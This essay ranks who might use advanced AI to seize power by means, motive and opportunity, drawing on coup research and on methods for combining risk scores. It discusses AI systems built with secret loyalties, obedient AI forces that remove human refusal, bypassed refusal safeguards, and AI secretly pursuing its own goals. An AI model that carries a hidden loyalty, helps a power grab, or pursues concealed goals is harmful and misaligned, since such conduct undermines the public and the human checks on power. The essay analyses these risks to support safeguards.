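# Ranking who might use AI to concentrate power by means, motive and opportunity

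## What does the framework rank, and where does it come from?

The means, motive and opportunity framework is a way to compare the people and organisations that might use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to seize power or make their existing power permanent. The usual candidates are the leaders of companies that build AI, heads of state, ruling parties, militaries, and small coalitions drawn from any of these. Means are whatever an actor can use to take or hold power, such as AI systems, money, armed force, legal authority and an organisation that carries out orders. Motive is the actor's reason for doing so, such as ambition, ideology, fear of a rival or a sincere belief that it would rule well. Opportunity consists of the circumstances that let the actor use its means, such as a crisis, weak courts and legislatures, or secrecy.

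The comparison helps people with limited time and political capital decide which safeguards to build first. Rules on what a chief executive may order an AI company's systems to do offer no protection against a president who commands an automated army, and parliamentary control of the army offers little against the chief executive.

### A method from criminal investigation

Detectives and prosecutors gave the three terms their familiar use. After a murder, a detective asks who had the weapon and the skill to use it, who stood to gain from the death, and who could have reached the victim at the time. A good alibi rules out opportunity, which clears a suspect whatever the motive. The three together seldom settle a case, since several people may own a knife, resent the victim and live on the same street. They shorten the list of suspects, but detectives need other evidence to identify the killer.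 Common-law prosecutors generally do not have to prove motive.

Ranking possible usurpers is harder than ranking suspects in a crime, because a detective knows that a crime took place, when and where, and that somebody did it. Evidence that clears one suspect therefore makes the others more likely to be guilty. A seizure of power may never happen, so the candidates' probabilities need not add up to one. All of them might be very unlikely to try, or two might try within the same decade, and evidence that the generals are loyal has little bearing on the heads of the AI companies. The actor at the top of the list may therefore pose only a small absolute risk.

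A detective can also establish opportunity from records such as phone data, camera footage or a train ticket. An analyst considering a future seizure of power has to imagine the circumstances and much of the means. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a handful of people could take over a state, deals with AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such capabilities were far beyond the AI of the time.

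No trial will test the answer either. Forethought suggests that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so good safeguards might keep them from considering it at all. If so, an accurate ranking that led to good safeguards would leave no evidence that it was accurate. The people on the list also haven't tried to seize power, which is a reason to score offices for means and opportunity where possible, and individuals only for motive. A president, for example, commands much the same forces whoever wins the election.

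### Similar schemes in the study of threats, war and crime

Military intelligence has long used a forward-looking version with two terms. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, went looking for the source of an adage she knew from her work as a defence analyst, that threat equals capability times intent. The earliest source she found was a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote:

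Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

On Greenhough's reading, the perceived threat falls to zero if either capability or intent does. She reports that Singer, writing about disarmament, concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations for safekeeping instead of dismantling them. The transfer would have removed their capability. She observes that the Cold War threat instead ended when the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent but left the capability.

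Singer's wording is more careful than the adage. Both factors are estimates and the product is a perception, so the formula describes what one government believes about another, not what the other will do. Scores for would-be usurpers likewise describe only what the scorer believes about them.

Singer also formalised what intelligence agencies were already doing. The US National Security Act of 1947 defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons, and the CIA titled a November 1950 estimate *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. Intentions proved harder to judge than capabilities. Matthew Perl compared American and British assessments from the early Cold War and found that analysts in the two countries agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Americans inferred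 intentions from communist ideology, while the British gave more weight to what the Soviet government did. An analyst of AI and power can expect the same imbalance, since computing power and soldiers are easier to measure than ambitions.

Singer has no term for opportunity, perhaps because two armed blocs facing each other across a border always have it. Later writers on intelligence often add opportunity and the target's vulnerability.

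The political scientists Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr sorted the causes of war under "opportunity" and "willingness". Opportunity is everything that makes a course of action possible for a state, including its own capabilities, so it covers both a detective's "means" and "opportunity". Willingness is leaders' readiness to choose that course, and corresponds roughly to motive. *Opportunity and Willingness as a Pre-Theoretical Framework In Explaining Wars* (2018) explains that Most and Starr call their scheme "pre-theoretical" because it treats concrete factors, such as a state's regime type or its preponderance of power, as sources of opportunity or willingness, and doesn't single out any of them as the condition for war. An arms build-up, for example, matters because it makes an attack feasible or because it frightens a neighbour into wanting one.

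Means, motive and opportunity work the same way for AI. A new data centre can add to a leader's means, a war scare can create an opportunity, and fear of prosecution can supply a motive, so these are not competing explanations. But the headings are so flexible that almost any event will fit under one of them. An analyst can use them to notice what is missing from a case, but can't predict anything from them without adding claims about which facts matter and how much.

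Routine activity theory, a criminological theory that Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, shifts attention away from the offender. Cohen and Felson wanted to know why crime in the United States had risen after the Second World War while many of the conditions that people blame for crime were improving. They argued that a predatory crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same time and place. Americans were spending more time away from home, and more of what they owned was light and valuable, so burglary could rise even if no more people were inclined to burgle.

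This is the most useful of the three schemes here because an analyst can use it to explain how the danger might grow without anyone's character getting worse. The guardians in a state are its courts, legislature and press, and also its own soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought describes human reluctance to obey unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. A government that replaces soldiers with obedient machines removes that guardian, whether or not anyone in the government intended a coup. How the three terms combine, and whether they multiply as Singer's do, is a separate dispute.

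### Power, extreme concentration and coups

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes an actor favours even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Their definition of extreme power concentration has three parts. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or control over what people know and believe. The actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. This disempowerment must also become entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

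Each part of the definition excludes some cases. A company that grows very rich by selling AI has acquired power, but it may have disempowered nobody. A junta that rules by force for two years and then falls to an army mutiny has disempowered many people but has not entrenched itself.

Stead and Hobbs think AI makes its largest break with the past in entrenchment. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders have depended on boards and senior executives. Ordinary people have had some leverage too, because rulers needed them to work, buy goods and serve as soldiers. Loyal AI systems could make all of these people dispensable. Many rulers have also lost power only when they died, but values built into AI systems could outlive the person who chose them.

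This definition doesn't need to mention motive, because it describes an outcome that could also come about without a plan. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists power grabs as one of three dynamics, alongside economic forces and the erosion of people's ability to understand events and act together. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, for instance, the government would lose one of its reasons to keep its citizens healthy and content, even if no one intended that. Means, motive and opportunity best suit deliberate power grabs. They can also help identify who would benefit from slow economic drift, but "attempt" is the wrong word for that process.

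The clearest form of power grab is a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, most often from within the military. In a military coup, officers remove the government, as Chile's did in 1973. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their own power, as President Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he dissolved Congress with the army's support. Officers already have force but lack legal authority, while a president has that authority and needs armed support.

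The head of an AI company starts with neither, and Forethought uses "coup" broadly enough to include such a person. Forethought separates coups that rely on military AI, in which someone gains control of enough autonomous weapons that they don't need human soldiers, from conventional coups and democratic backsliding, which AI could make easier.

Forethought finds three risk factors behind both. Leaders of institutions could replace their staff with an AI workforce loyal to them alone. AI systems could have secret loyalties, serving one person or group while appearing to serve the institution that runs them. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI capabilities that are useful for seizing power and much stronger than anyone else's.

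Means, motive and opportunity is a different way to sort material from Forethought, 80,000 Hours, and Stead and Hobbs, none of whom use those categories. 80,000 Hours and Stead and Hobbs write about dynamics and components instead. Sorting the material this way shows that motive gets much less attention than means and opportunity. A loyal AI workforce and exclusive access are means, but they also widen opportunity by removing people who might refuse or report what they see. A secret loyalty adds concealment. Forethought's main remark on motive is that leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, apart from any wish to seize power. For example, a chief executive who only wants fewer arguments from staff could end up with the means for a coup.

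### Attempt, success and extent of control

One actor can be "more dangerous" than another in three ways: it may be more likely to try to seize power, more likely to succeed if it tries, or able to gain more control if it succeeds. Motive mainly affects whether an actor tries, and means mainly affect whether it succeeds. Opportunity affects both, since an opening may tempt an actor that would otherwise not have tried.

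The extent of an actor's control depends on what they have captured. 80,000 Hours points out that a power grab over one institution is not yet extreme power concentration, and might be far from it, because no institution today makes all the important decisions. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. But Forethought thinks very rapid AI development might make one country so dominant that whoever staged a coup there could effectively control the rest of the world.

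Some invented figures show how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose a general in a country of 10 million people has a 20% chance of attempting a coup over some period, and the attempt would succeed half the time. Suppose the head of a leading AI project has a 1% chance of making an attempt, which would succeed one time in ten. The general is then a hundred times likelier to end up in power (10% against 0.1%). But if the AI leader's success would mean control over all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected number of people they would control is 8 million, against 1 million for the general. If the AI leader would control only a country of 340 million, their figure drops to 340,000 and the general is ahead again, even though neither actor's means, motive or opportunity for the initial seizure has changed.

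Published statements do not always make clear what is being ranked. Forethought names leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and elsewhere says the same three groups pose "the biggest risks". The people most likely to stage a coup could also pose the biggest risks, but showing this requires a separate argument about what each of them would control afterwards.

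## What do studies of coups show about who tries and who succeeds?

Coups are the best-recorded way of seizing power, and political scientists have long studied why some officers attempt them and others don't. Their work is the closest we have to a test of means, motive and opportunity on real cases, although almost all the cases involve people already inside governments or armies.

### How often coups happen, and where

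Many researchers use the data in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting head of government. An attempt succeeds if that person is out of office for at least a week. Powell's doctoral thesis, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), reports that the data contain 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. That is seven or eight attempts a year worldwide, about half of them successful. Timoneda et al., citing a different dataset called Colpus, write that coup attempts fail more often than not. More recently, between 2020 and 2023, soldiers took power in Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon, and twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso.

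A coup attempt is unlikely in any one country and year. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, covered 167 states from 1960 to 2000 and found at least one attempt in 290 of 5,463 country-years, or about 5%. The risk varied widely. Africa had 72 successful coups and 60 failed attempts, while Europe outside its central region had one success and seven failures. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium and Italy had none. Belkin and Schofer also count none for France, although generals in Algiers rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle in April 1961, so the counts depend partly on judgement.

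These figures leave out executive coups. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the target of a coup is the head of government, so a president who shuts down parliament doesn't count as a plotter. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and "autocoups", most scholars use this definition. Yet executive coups seem to be more common than military ones in established democracies, where military coups have almost vanished. Measuring the difference would take a separate dataset of takeovers by incumbents. President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament in July 2021 and denied that this was a coup. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, which he described as a warning to an obstructive opposition. The National Assembly voted it down within hours, and he lost his office the following April. Ranking actors by the standard counts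 would put generals far ahead of presidents, partly because the definition excludes takeovers by presidents.

### Motive, opportunity and underlying risk

S. E. Finer's *The Man on Horseback* (1962), a classic study of soldiers in politics, separates the motives for a coup from the opportunities. According to Belkin and Schofer's summary, Finer traces opportunity to civilians' dependence on the army in wartime, domestic crises such as civil wars or power vacuums, and public admiration for the army. Means matter less in this scheme, since every army already has weapons and a chain of command.

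Belkin and Schofer accept the distinction but think "opportunity" mixes up two very different situations. When they wrote, neither Syria nor France had seen a successful coup for more than thirty years. In France, the courts, the press and civilian institutions left officers no realistic opening. Syria's rulers denied officers an opening through "coup-proofing": they bought officers off, filled the army with members of loyal groups and set rival forces to watch each other. If those efforts had lapsed, plots would probably have returned. An absence of coups can therefore mean that a country is safe or that its rulers are working hard to prevent them.

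Belkin and Schofer built an index of underlying risk to tell the two apart. They started with 21 causes that other scholars had proposed and excluded short-term triggers, which affect when a coup happens but can't cause one in a country that isn't already vulnerable. They kept three causes, which were weak civil society, low legitimacy and a successful coup within the past ten years. They measured civil society by memberships in international non-governmental organisations, and legitimacy by how open and settled political competition was.

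The index is good at separating countries with a low risk of coups from those with a high risk. The quarter of country-years with the lowest scores had seven coups and failed attempts, or one every 195 country-years. The highest quarter had 198, or one every seven country-years. The index is much worse at predicting the year of a coup. Belkin and Schofer predicted a coup wherever the estimated probability passed 8%. The index alone identified 55% of the country-years with coups, but about 87% of its coup predictions were wrong. Their full model, which also included wealth, region, unrest and other factors, identified 67%, and 78% of its coup predictions were wrong.

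They also tried to predict a country's first coup since 1945. The index flagged 47% of these, and about 96% of its alarms were false. A seizure of power that relied on advanced AI would be the first of its kind, so nobody has 40 years of cases to build an index from. An analyst might be able to say which kinds of institution are vulnerable, but a forecast of who will act, and when, would deserve very little confidence.

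### What predicts attempts, and what predicts success

In his thesis, Powell used data on 151 states from 1962 to 2008 to estimate coup attempts and coup success separately. The first stage of his statistical model estimates the probability that a country has a coup attempt in a given year. The second estimates whether an attempt succeeds, with a correction for covering only the places where somebody tried.

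He explained coup attempts by soldiers' disposition, meaning their willingness to act, and their ability to organise a plot. No dataset records what soldiers want, so he assumed that well-funded soldiers have less to gain from a coup. He measured their funding by military spending per soldier and their equipment by the number of armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers. He measured ability by the obstacles that rulers create when they divide their forces into rival bodies, a form of coup-proofing called counterbalancing. He expected purges to reduce both disposition and ability, because a purge removes suspect officers and leaves the army less competent.

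The table gives his results for a rise from a low to a high value of each measure, in most rows from the 20th to the 80th percentile.

| Measure | Stands for | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per soldier | Disposition | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Falls |
| Armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers | Disposition | Falls by 31% | No clear change |
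| Paramilitary share of all forces | Ability | No clear change | Falls by 31% |
| Number of separate ground forces | Ability | No clear change | Falls from 77% to 22% |
| Index of the number and size of rival forces | Ability | No clear change | Falls from 69% to 36% |
| Purges and cuts in troop numbers | Both | No clear change | No clear change |

On these results, contented soldiers are less likely to try, and soldiers who face rival forces are less likely to succeed. The evidence on rival forces is weaker than the size of the effects suggests, because all three measures are statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold, and the result for the combined index comes from just 83 cases. Powell's 2012 journal article on the same question, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers 1961 to 2000 and concludes more broadly that both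 strategies deter "coup activity". Powell (2017) cites several studies, including his own, in which coup-proofing lowers the likelihood of coups.

The average may also hide differences between plotters. In a study of the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best safeguard depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers would attempt the coup.

Powell found that coup attempts are much more likely in countries that have had one recently. The chance of an attempt is 38% if there was one in the previous year, 17% after five years without one, and about 5% after ten. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025) describes a cycle in which each coup makes the next more likely, unless something such as economic development or competitive elections changes the country. National wealth had no clear effect on attempts after Powell accounted for spending per soldier.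 He infers that wealth reduces attempts mainly by giving governments money to spend on their armies.

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) for more than 30 years, used both money and rival forces to prevent coups. Soon after he took power, his commanders made him dismiss a prime minister he had chosen, and he came to fear them. By 1975 he had more than doubled spending per soldier, and he later built up a presidential division, a civil guard and several other forces beside the regular army. Would-be plotters gave up, but the army became bad at fighting. The measures that kept his generals from taking over also helped entrench his own rule, which makes coup-proofing an awkward safeguard for anyone worried about concentrated power in general. Even a failed coup may help a ruler strengthen his hold on power. Timoneda et al. argue that coups can open the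 way for dictators to concentrate power in their own hands.

### Why a minority can win

Powell found that well-funded soldiers who attempt a coup are less likely to succeed. He had thought they might be more likely to, because they are better trained and equipped. His explanation is that the money gives the rest of the army a reason to resist the plotters.

That fits an argument Naunihal Singh makes in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of why military coups succeed or fail. Plotters are usually a small part of the army, and when a coup begins most units have not taken a side. Their commanders may have opinions about who should govern, but they also want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting fellow soldiers. So each of them tries to guess what the others will do, which game theorists call a coordination problem. Most commanders will join a coup they expect to succeed and stay loyal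 if they expect it to fail, so the same plot with the same weapons can succeed or collapse depending on what they expect. A minority can therefore win if it convinces the rest of the army that it has already won.

A simplified model, which is not Singh's own, shows how loyalty enters into this. Suppose that an uncommitted commander gains 1 from being on the winning side and loses 1 from being on the losing side. The commander also values loyalty to the government at L, whoever wins, and believes that the coup will succeed with probability p. Joining the coup is then worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Staying loyal is worth (1 − p) − p + L, or 1 − 2p + L. The commander joins if

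p > 1/2 + L/4

A commander with no loyalty (L = 0) joins whichever side looks more likely to win. If L is 1, the commander must be more than 75% sure the coup will succeed to join it, and if L is 2 or more, even certainty isn't enough. Good pay and respect for the constitution can both raise L, so Powell's spending per soldier and Belkin and Schofer's legitimacy can both affect the commander's choice.

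Expectations and loyalty both mattered in Spain's failed coup of February 1981. Armed officers held the members of parliament hostage, and King Juan Carlos went on television in uniform to say that he had ordered the army to uphold the constitution. Most commanders stayed loyal, and the coup collapsed by the next day. Civilians can also defeat a coup. In 1920 Wolfgang Kapp's supporters occupied the chancellery in Berlin, but German workers responded with a general strike and he fled the country. Finer attributed the coup's failure to the strength of Germany's civil institutions.

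Singh's theory is hard to test against the main alternative, the view that the stronger force wins. Nobody measures commanders' expectations during a coup, so historians have to reconstruct them afterwards, when they already know who won. Powell's results on rival forces fit either view, because a presidential guard adds firepower to the government's side and everyone also expects it to resist. The two views differ most over small plots against large armies. If Singh is right, having few supporters at the start is a weaker reason to rule an actor out than it appears.

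### What the record leaves out

People attempt coups when they think they have a good enough chance, so past attempts are not a representative sample of everyone who might want power. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, describes coups as gambles in which the plotters win or lose everything. Suppose 100 officers would like to rule, and 90 have a 5% chance of success while ten have a 50% chance. If only those ten act, about half of the observed coups succeed, although the average chance across all 100 officers was less than 10%. The historical success rate of one half therefore describes people who thought the moment was right. Applying it to a general or a company head who has made no attempt would probably overstate their chances.

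The same selection can make safeguards look weaker than they are. If rival forces frighten off the worst-prepared plotters, those who go ahead are unusually well prepared, and their successes will make rival forces look ineffective. Powell's two-stage model is meant to correct for this. But he reports the same variables for both stages of his main model, so the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the statistical form of the data. A more secure correction would need a variable that affects whether officers attempt a coup but not whether they succeed, and such a variable is hard to find.

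Coup studies offer less evidence about motive than about means or opportunity. Researchers have proposed around 100 possible causes of coups without reaching a consensus. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 of them in about three million versions of a statistical model. Researchers usually infer motive from conditions such as poverty, unrest, low military budgets and past coups, which describe a country or an army as a whole. Belkin and Schofer left officers' personal grievances out of their index of coup risk, partly because nobody can measure them across many countries, and partly because grievances change quickly and lead to coups only where the state is already vulnerable.

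Powell makes a similar point about the reasons commentators give for particular coups. Soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 during a dispute over presidential term limits. His opponents accused him of wanting to abolish them, which he denied. In 2010, soldiers removed President Mamadou Tandja of Niger after he had abolished term limits there. But the leaders of Chad and Algeria had also abolished term limits, and no coup followed in either country. A grievance found in countries with and without coups can't explain why only some of them had coups.

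Personal ambition may still matter. Where the means and opportunity already exist, one person's character might decide whether a coup happens, and a study of country-level data would not detect that. Studies of coups give an analyst some grounds for scoring institutions, but almost none for scoring a named person's motives.

### If AI systems replace the soldiers

An army of obedient machines would have none of the uncommitted commanders that Singh describes. Coup plotters would no longer have to win them over, the step at which many past coups have failed, and the contest would be over who controls the machines.

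Developers could restore something like loyalty by building systems that refuse unlawful orders. In the model above, they would be setting L in advance for every copy at once, whereas human commanders differ from one another and decide separately. A working safeguard might stop a coup completely, but if someone removes or bypasses it, there may be no reluctant minority left to resist.

Automation could affect whether a coup succeeds well before machines replace every soldier. If one person controls machines that make up 40% of a country's fighting strength, human commanders know that this part of the army won't hesitate or change sides. They may decide to join the coup because they expect that person to win, for the reasons Singh gives. A small, reliable force would therefore have much more influence than its size suggests.

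Counterbalancing might still work. Rival AI forces could check one another, as long as different people control them and no one person can alter all of them. Several forces that run on the same AI model under one administrator would not be real rivals. Generous funding was associated with fewer coup attempts in Powell's data, but it would lose most of its effect with AI forces because machines have no grievances to settle.

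AI might also increase the number of coup attempts. Records of coups include few people who wanted power but expected their own soldiers to refuse, because most of them never acted. If AI removed that obstacle, some of them might try. The low rate of coups in rich democracies would then be a poor guide to future attempts, because it comes from a time when plotters had to persuade soldiers to join them.

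## Do means, motive and opportunity multiply, or can one make up for another?

The chance of a successful coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Many people would also multiply means, motive and opportunity, so that an actor who lacks any one of them poses almost no danger. Others would let overwhelming means make up for a weak motive, since people who command an army can change their minds. Analysts who agree on every score can still rank different actors first if they combine the scores differently.

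### Four rules and three invented actors

Suppose an analyst gives each actor a score from 0 to 1 on each factor. Four simple rules turn the three scores into one:

- Weighted average = a × means + b × motive + c × opportunity, where a + b + c = 1
- Product = means × motive × opportunity
- Geometric mean = the cube root of the product
- Minimum = the lowest of the three scores

The table lists the means, motive and opportunity, in that order, of three invented actors. P has large forces and a clear opportunity but hardly wants to rule. Q is middling on all three. R is very ambitious and has a fairly good opportunity, but few resources. The average gives the three factors equal weight.

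| Rule | P (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) | Q (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | R (0.2, 0.9, 0.7) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 | P, R, Q |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.126 | R, Q, P |
| Geometric mean | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.501 | R, Q, P |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Q, R, P |

Each of the three comes first under at least one rule.

The average is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high score on one factor offsets a low score on another. Under this rule, a given increase in means adds the same amount of danger whether or not the actor wants power. An actor with perfect scores for means and opportunity but no desire for power would score 0.67 and rank above P, Q and R. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the analyst gives motive half the weight and the other two factors a quarter each, R leads with 0.675, and P and Q tie at 0.50.

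Multiplying the scores means that a near-zero score on one factor pulls the product to near zero. Extra means raise the product a lot for an ambitious person with an opportunity, and hardly at all for anyone else. But small errors in the scores can change the ranking. If R's means are 0.19 instead of 0.20, R's product falls to 0.120 and Q takes first place. If P's motive is 0.16 instead of 0.10, a finer difference than anyone can measure, P's product rises to 0.130 and P goes from last to first.

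The geometric mean ranks actors in the same order as the product, because taking a cube root never changes which of two numbers is larger. Unlike the product, it keeps scores on the original scale, so an actor with 0.5 on every factor scores 0.5. The minimum assumes that only the weakest factor counts, so R could become twice as ambitious without any change in the score.

The power mean provides rules in between. It raises each score to a power r, averages the results and takes the r-th root. With r = 1 it is the ordinary average, it approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, and it approaches the minimum as r becomes very negative. P leads R at r = 1, but R leads P by 0.554 to 0.544 at r = 0.5. So an analyst who thinks the factors only partly make up for one another can't assume that P ranks above R.

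The rule also affects which safeguard looks best. Under the equal-weight average, lowering any factor by 0.1 reduces the total by the same amount. Under the product, lowering R's means from 0.2 to 0.1 halves R's score, while lowering R's motive from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces it by only a ninth. Someone who accepts the product would therefore focus more on keeping weapons and computing power out of R's reach than on R's motive.

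### What the scores have to measure

Scores often begin as labels. An analyst who can't measure ambition may call it low, medium or high, and then write 1, 2 or 3. The FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*, written for people who manage information risk, warns that such numbers only sort things and that nobody should multiply them.

Suppose one actor is high on means and opportunity but low on motive, while another is medium on all three. If low, medium and high are scored 1, 2 and 3, the actors' products are 9 and 8, so the first ranks higher. If they are scored 1, 3 and 4, the products are 16 and 27, so the second ranks higher, even though the levels are still in the same order. Averages also depend on the scores, since the first actor leads under the first set and the two tie under the second. Of these three methods, only ranking actors by their lowest factor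 gives the same result for any scores that keep the levels in order, and only if "medium" marks a comparable level on each factor.

The product also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 0.1 to every motive score in the table, as if the analyst had put the bottom of the scale a little lower, raises everyone's average by the same amount. But it reverses the order of the products, which become 0.162 for P, 0.150 for Q and 0.140 for R.

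Probabilities avoid both problems, because 0 means impossible and 0.4 is twice 0.2. But the analyst then has to name an event and a period. For example, "motive: 0.4" could become "a 40% chance that this general would order a coup within ten years, if he thought it would work". The analyst should also hesitate to assign a zero, because nobody can establish that another person has no wish for power. If a small probability of motive is rounded to zero, multiplying gives a total score of zero even for an actor with ample means and opportunity.

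The Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of health, education and income, went through a similar dispute. In 2010 its designers replaced the average of the three with the geometric mean, as Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, they did so because the old index treated the three as perfect substitutes, so a country could fully make up for short lives with high incomes.

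Critics complained that the change made Africa look much worse than it should. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* includes a reply from the index's team, who said that people should judge a method by its principles and not by whether they like the result. The same advice applies to ranking who might use AI to concentrate power, because an analyst who tries several rules and keeps the one that puts the actor they already suspected on top learns nothing from the ranking.

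The new rule barely changed the countries' order, however. Zambrano (2013), in *An axiomatization of the human development index*, explains that the new index penalises uneven achievement, unlike the old one, but reports a Spearman rank correlation of 0.9991 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Countries that do well on health usually do well on education and income too, so few of them are as lopsided as P and R. Candidates for seizing power may well be lopsided, because a general has troops but no data centres and the head of an AI company has the reverse, so the choice of rule probably matters much more for them than for countries.

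### Steps multiply and routes combine

If the scores are probabilities, there is less room for argument about the rule. An outcome that needs several things to happen has a probability equal to their product, as long as each one takes the earlier ones into account:

P(seizure) = P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given both) × P(success, given all three)

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, has reasoned in roughly this way about the United States. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Filan asked him how likely an AI-enabled coup was there. Davidson said about 10%, but called the number "very made up" and didn't specify a time period.

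He thought some of the steps fairly likely. A few companies would probably develop AI far beyond human ability, their chief executives would face few effective checks, and those executives would probably want somewhat more power. He was less sure that a key executive would do something really egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, or that the plan would work, and he suggested 40% for each. For the plan to work, the loyalty would have to spread into military systems, and the plotters would need to trust that the AI wasn't secretly pursuing goals of its own.

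Two steps at 40% each multiply to 16%. For the total to be 10%, the likelier steps would need a combined probability of about 63%, for example three steps at 85% each. Davidson didn't work this out, and he presented the calculation as a rough range. His steps also don't match means, motive and opportunity neatly. He thought an executive might hold back because a secret loyalty was a step too far, which concerns motive, or might find that the world had put checks in place by then, which concerns opportunity.

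As he talked, Davidson began to think that 10% might be too low. A company's leaders could take power, or the president could, and he said that perhaps one should add the two routes. Adding is nearly right for small probabilities. Braumoeller (2004), in *Boolean logit and probit in Stata*, gives the exact rule for two independent causes, either of which is enough:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

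Braumoeller gives the example of a person with a 50% chance of a heart attack from diet and an independent 50% chance from heredity. The combined chance is 75%, not the 100% that adding them would give. Similarly, two independent routes to a coup with a 16% chance each give a combined chance of 29%, slightly less than the sum of 32%.

The two routes are unlikely to be independent, because very rapid AI progress and weak oversight would help both a company and a president. Suppose both routes share the first 40% step, for example a loss of outside oversight, and each then has its own separate 40% step. The chance that at least one route works is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or about 26%. It would be 16% if both routes always worked in the same circumstances, and 32% if they could never both work. For Davidson's figures, then, whether to count a second route matters more than how to combine the two.

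The opposite mistake is to add the probabilities of steps that must all happen. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, a critique of American counter-terrorism spending, accuses officials of adding probabilities that they should have multiplied. Adding the probabilities of Davidson's two uncertain steps would give 80%, five times the correct figure.

In real cases, some conditions are usually required while others can substitute for one another. Braumoeller gives the example of a 1998 American opinion poll about whether President Bill Clinton should stay in office if he had obstructed justice. In his model, people who wanted Clinton to stay accepted Clinton's moral values and held at least one of three other beliefs: that he hadn't encouraged a witness to lie, that the matter was unimportant, or that it was private. Fitted to 239 respondents, the model classified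 76% of them correctly. A model of power seizures could similarly require a motive, an opportunity and at least one of several kinds of means.

Braumoeller (2003), in *Causal Complexity and the Study of Politics*, applies the method to the similar question of how capabilities and willingness contribute to starting international disputes. Theory and case studies had disagreed with statistical studies on this, and Braumoeller argues that models built on the right logic can explain why. Standard statistical models add up the effects of causes, so they can miss a cause that matters only when another is present. For example, an army might matter only if its commander wants to use it.

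Researchers could fit models of this kind to the coup data, but not to AI-enabled takeovers. Even for coups, the same variables might explain both means and motive, so the model would have the same weakness as Powell's.

### When the factors go together

Analysts usually score means, motive and opportunity separately, without considering whether motive depends on means, and then multiply the scores. This is correct only if the factors are independent, and there are good reasons to think they aren't. Ambitious people seek posts in armies, ministries and companies, so those who hold these posts probably want power more than the average person does. An unexpected opportunity can also make someone want power who didn't before.

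An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of a group of senior people have the means to seize power, 10% have the motive and 10% get an opening. If the three are independent, 0.1% of the group have all three. But if 40% of those with means also have the motive, and half of those with both get an opening, 2% have all three, which is twenty times as many. The separate 10% estimates are consistent with any overlap from zero to 10% of the group.

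Means and motive can also be negatively correlated. Boards and voters may keep visibly ambitious people out of powerful posts, and rulers purge officers they suspect. Powell's well-paid soldiers have means but less to gain from a coup. Where such filters work, the product of separate estimates will be too high. To decide whether to adjust it up or down, an analyst needs to ask how the person came to hold the post. Someone who fought for years to gain control of an organisation has shown more appetite for power than someone who inherited it.

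Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticised a similar formula from counter-terrorism. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s *Definition of Risk*, a training page, calls it a widely used approach:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that someone attacks, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm that follows. These correspond to the chance that an actor tries to seize power, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and how much control the actor would gain. Cox's objections therefore apply to any ranking that multiplies those three.

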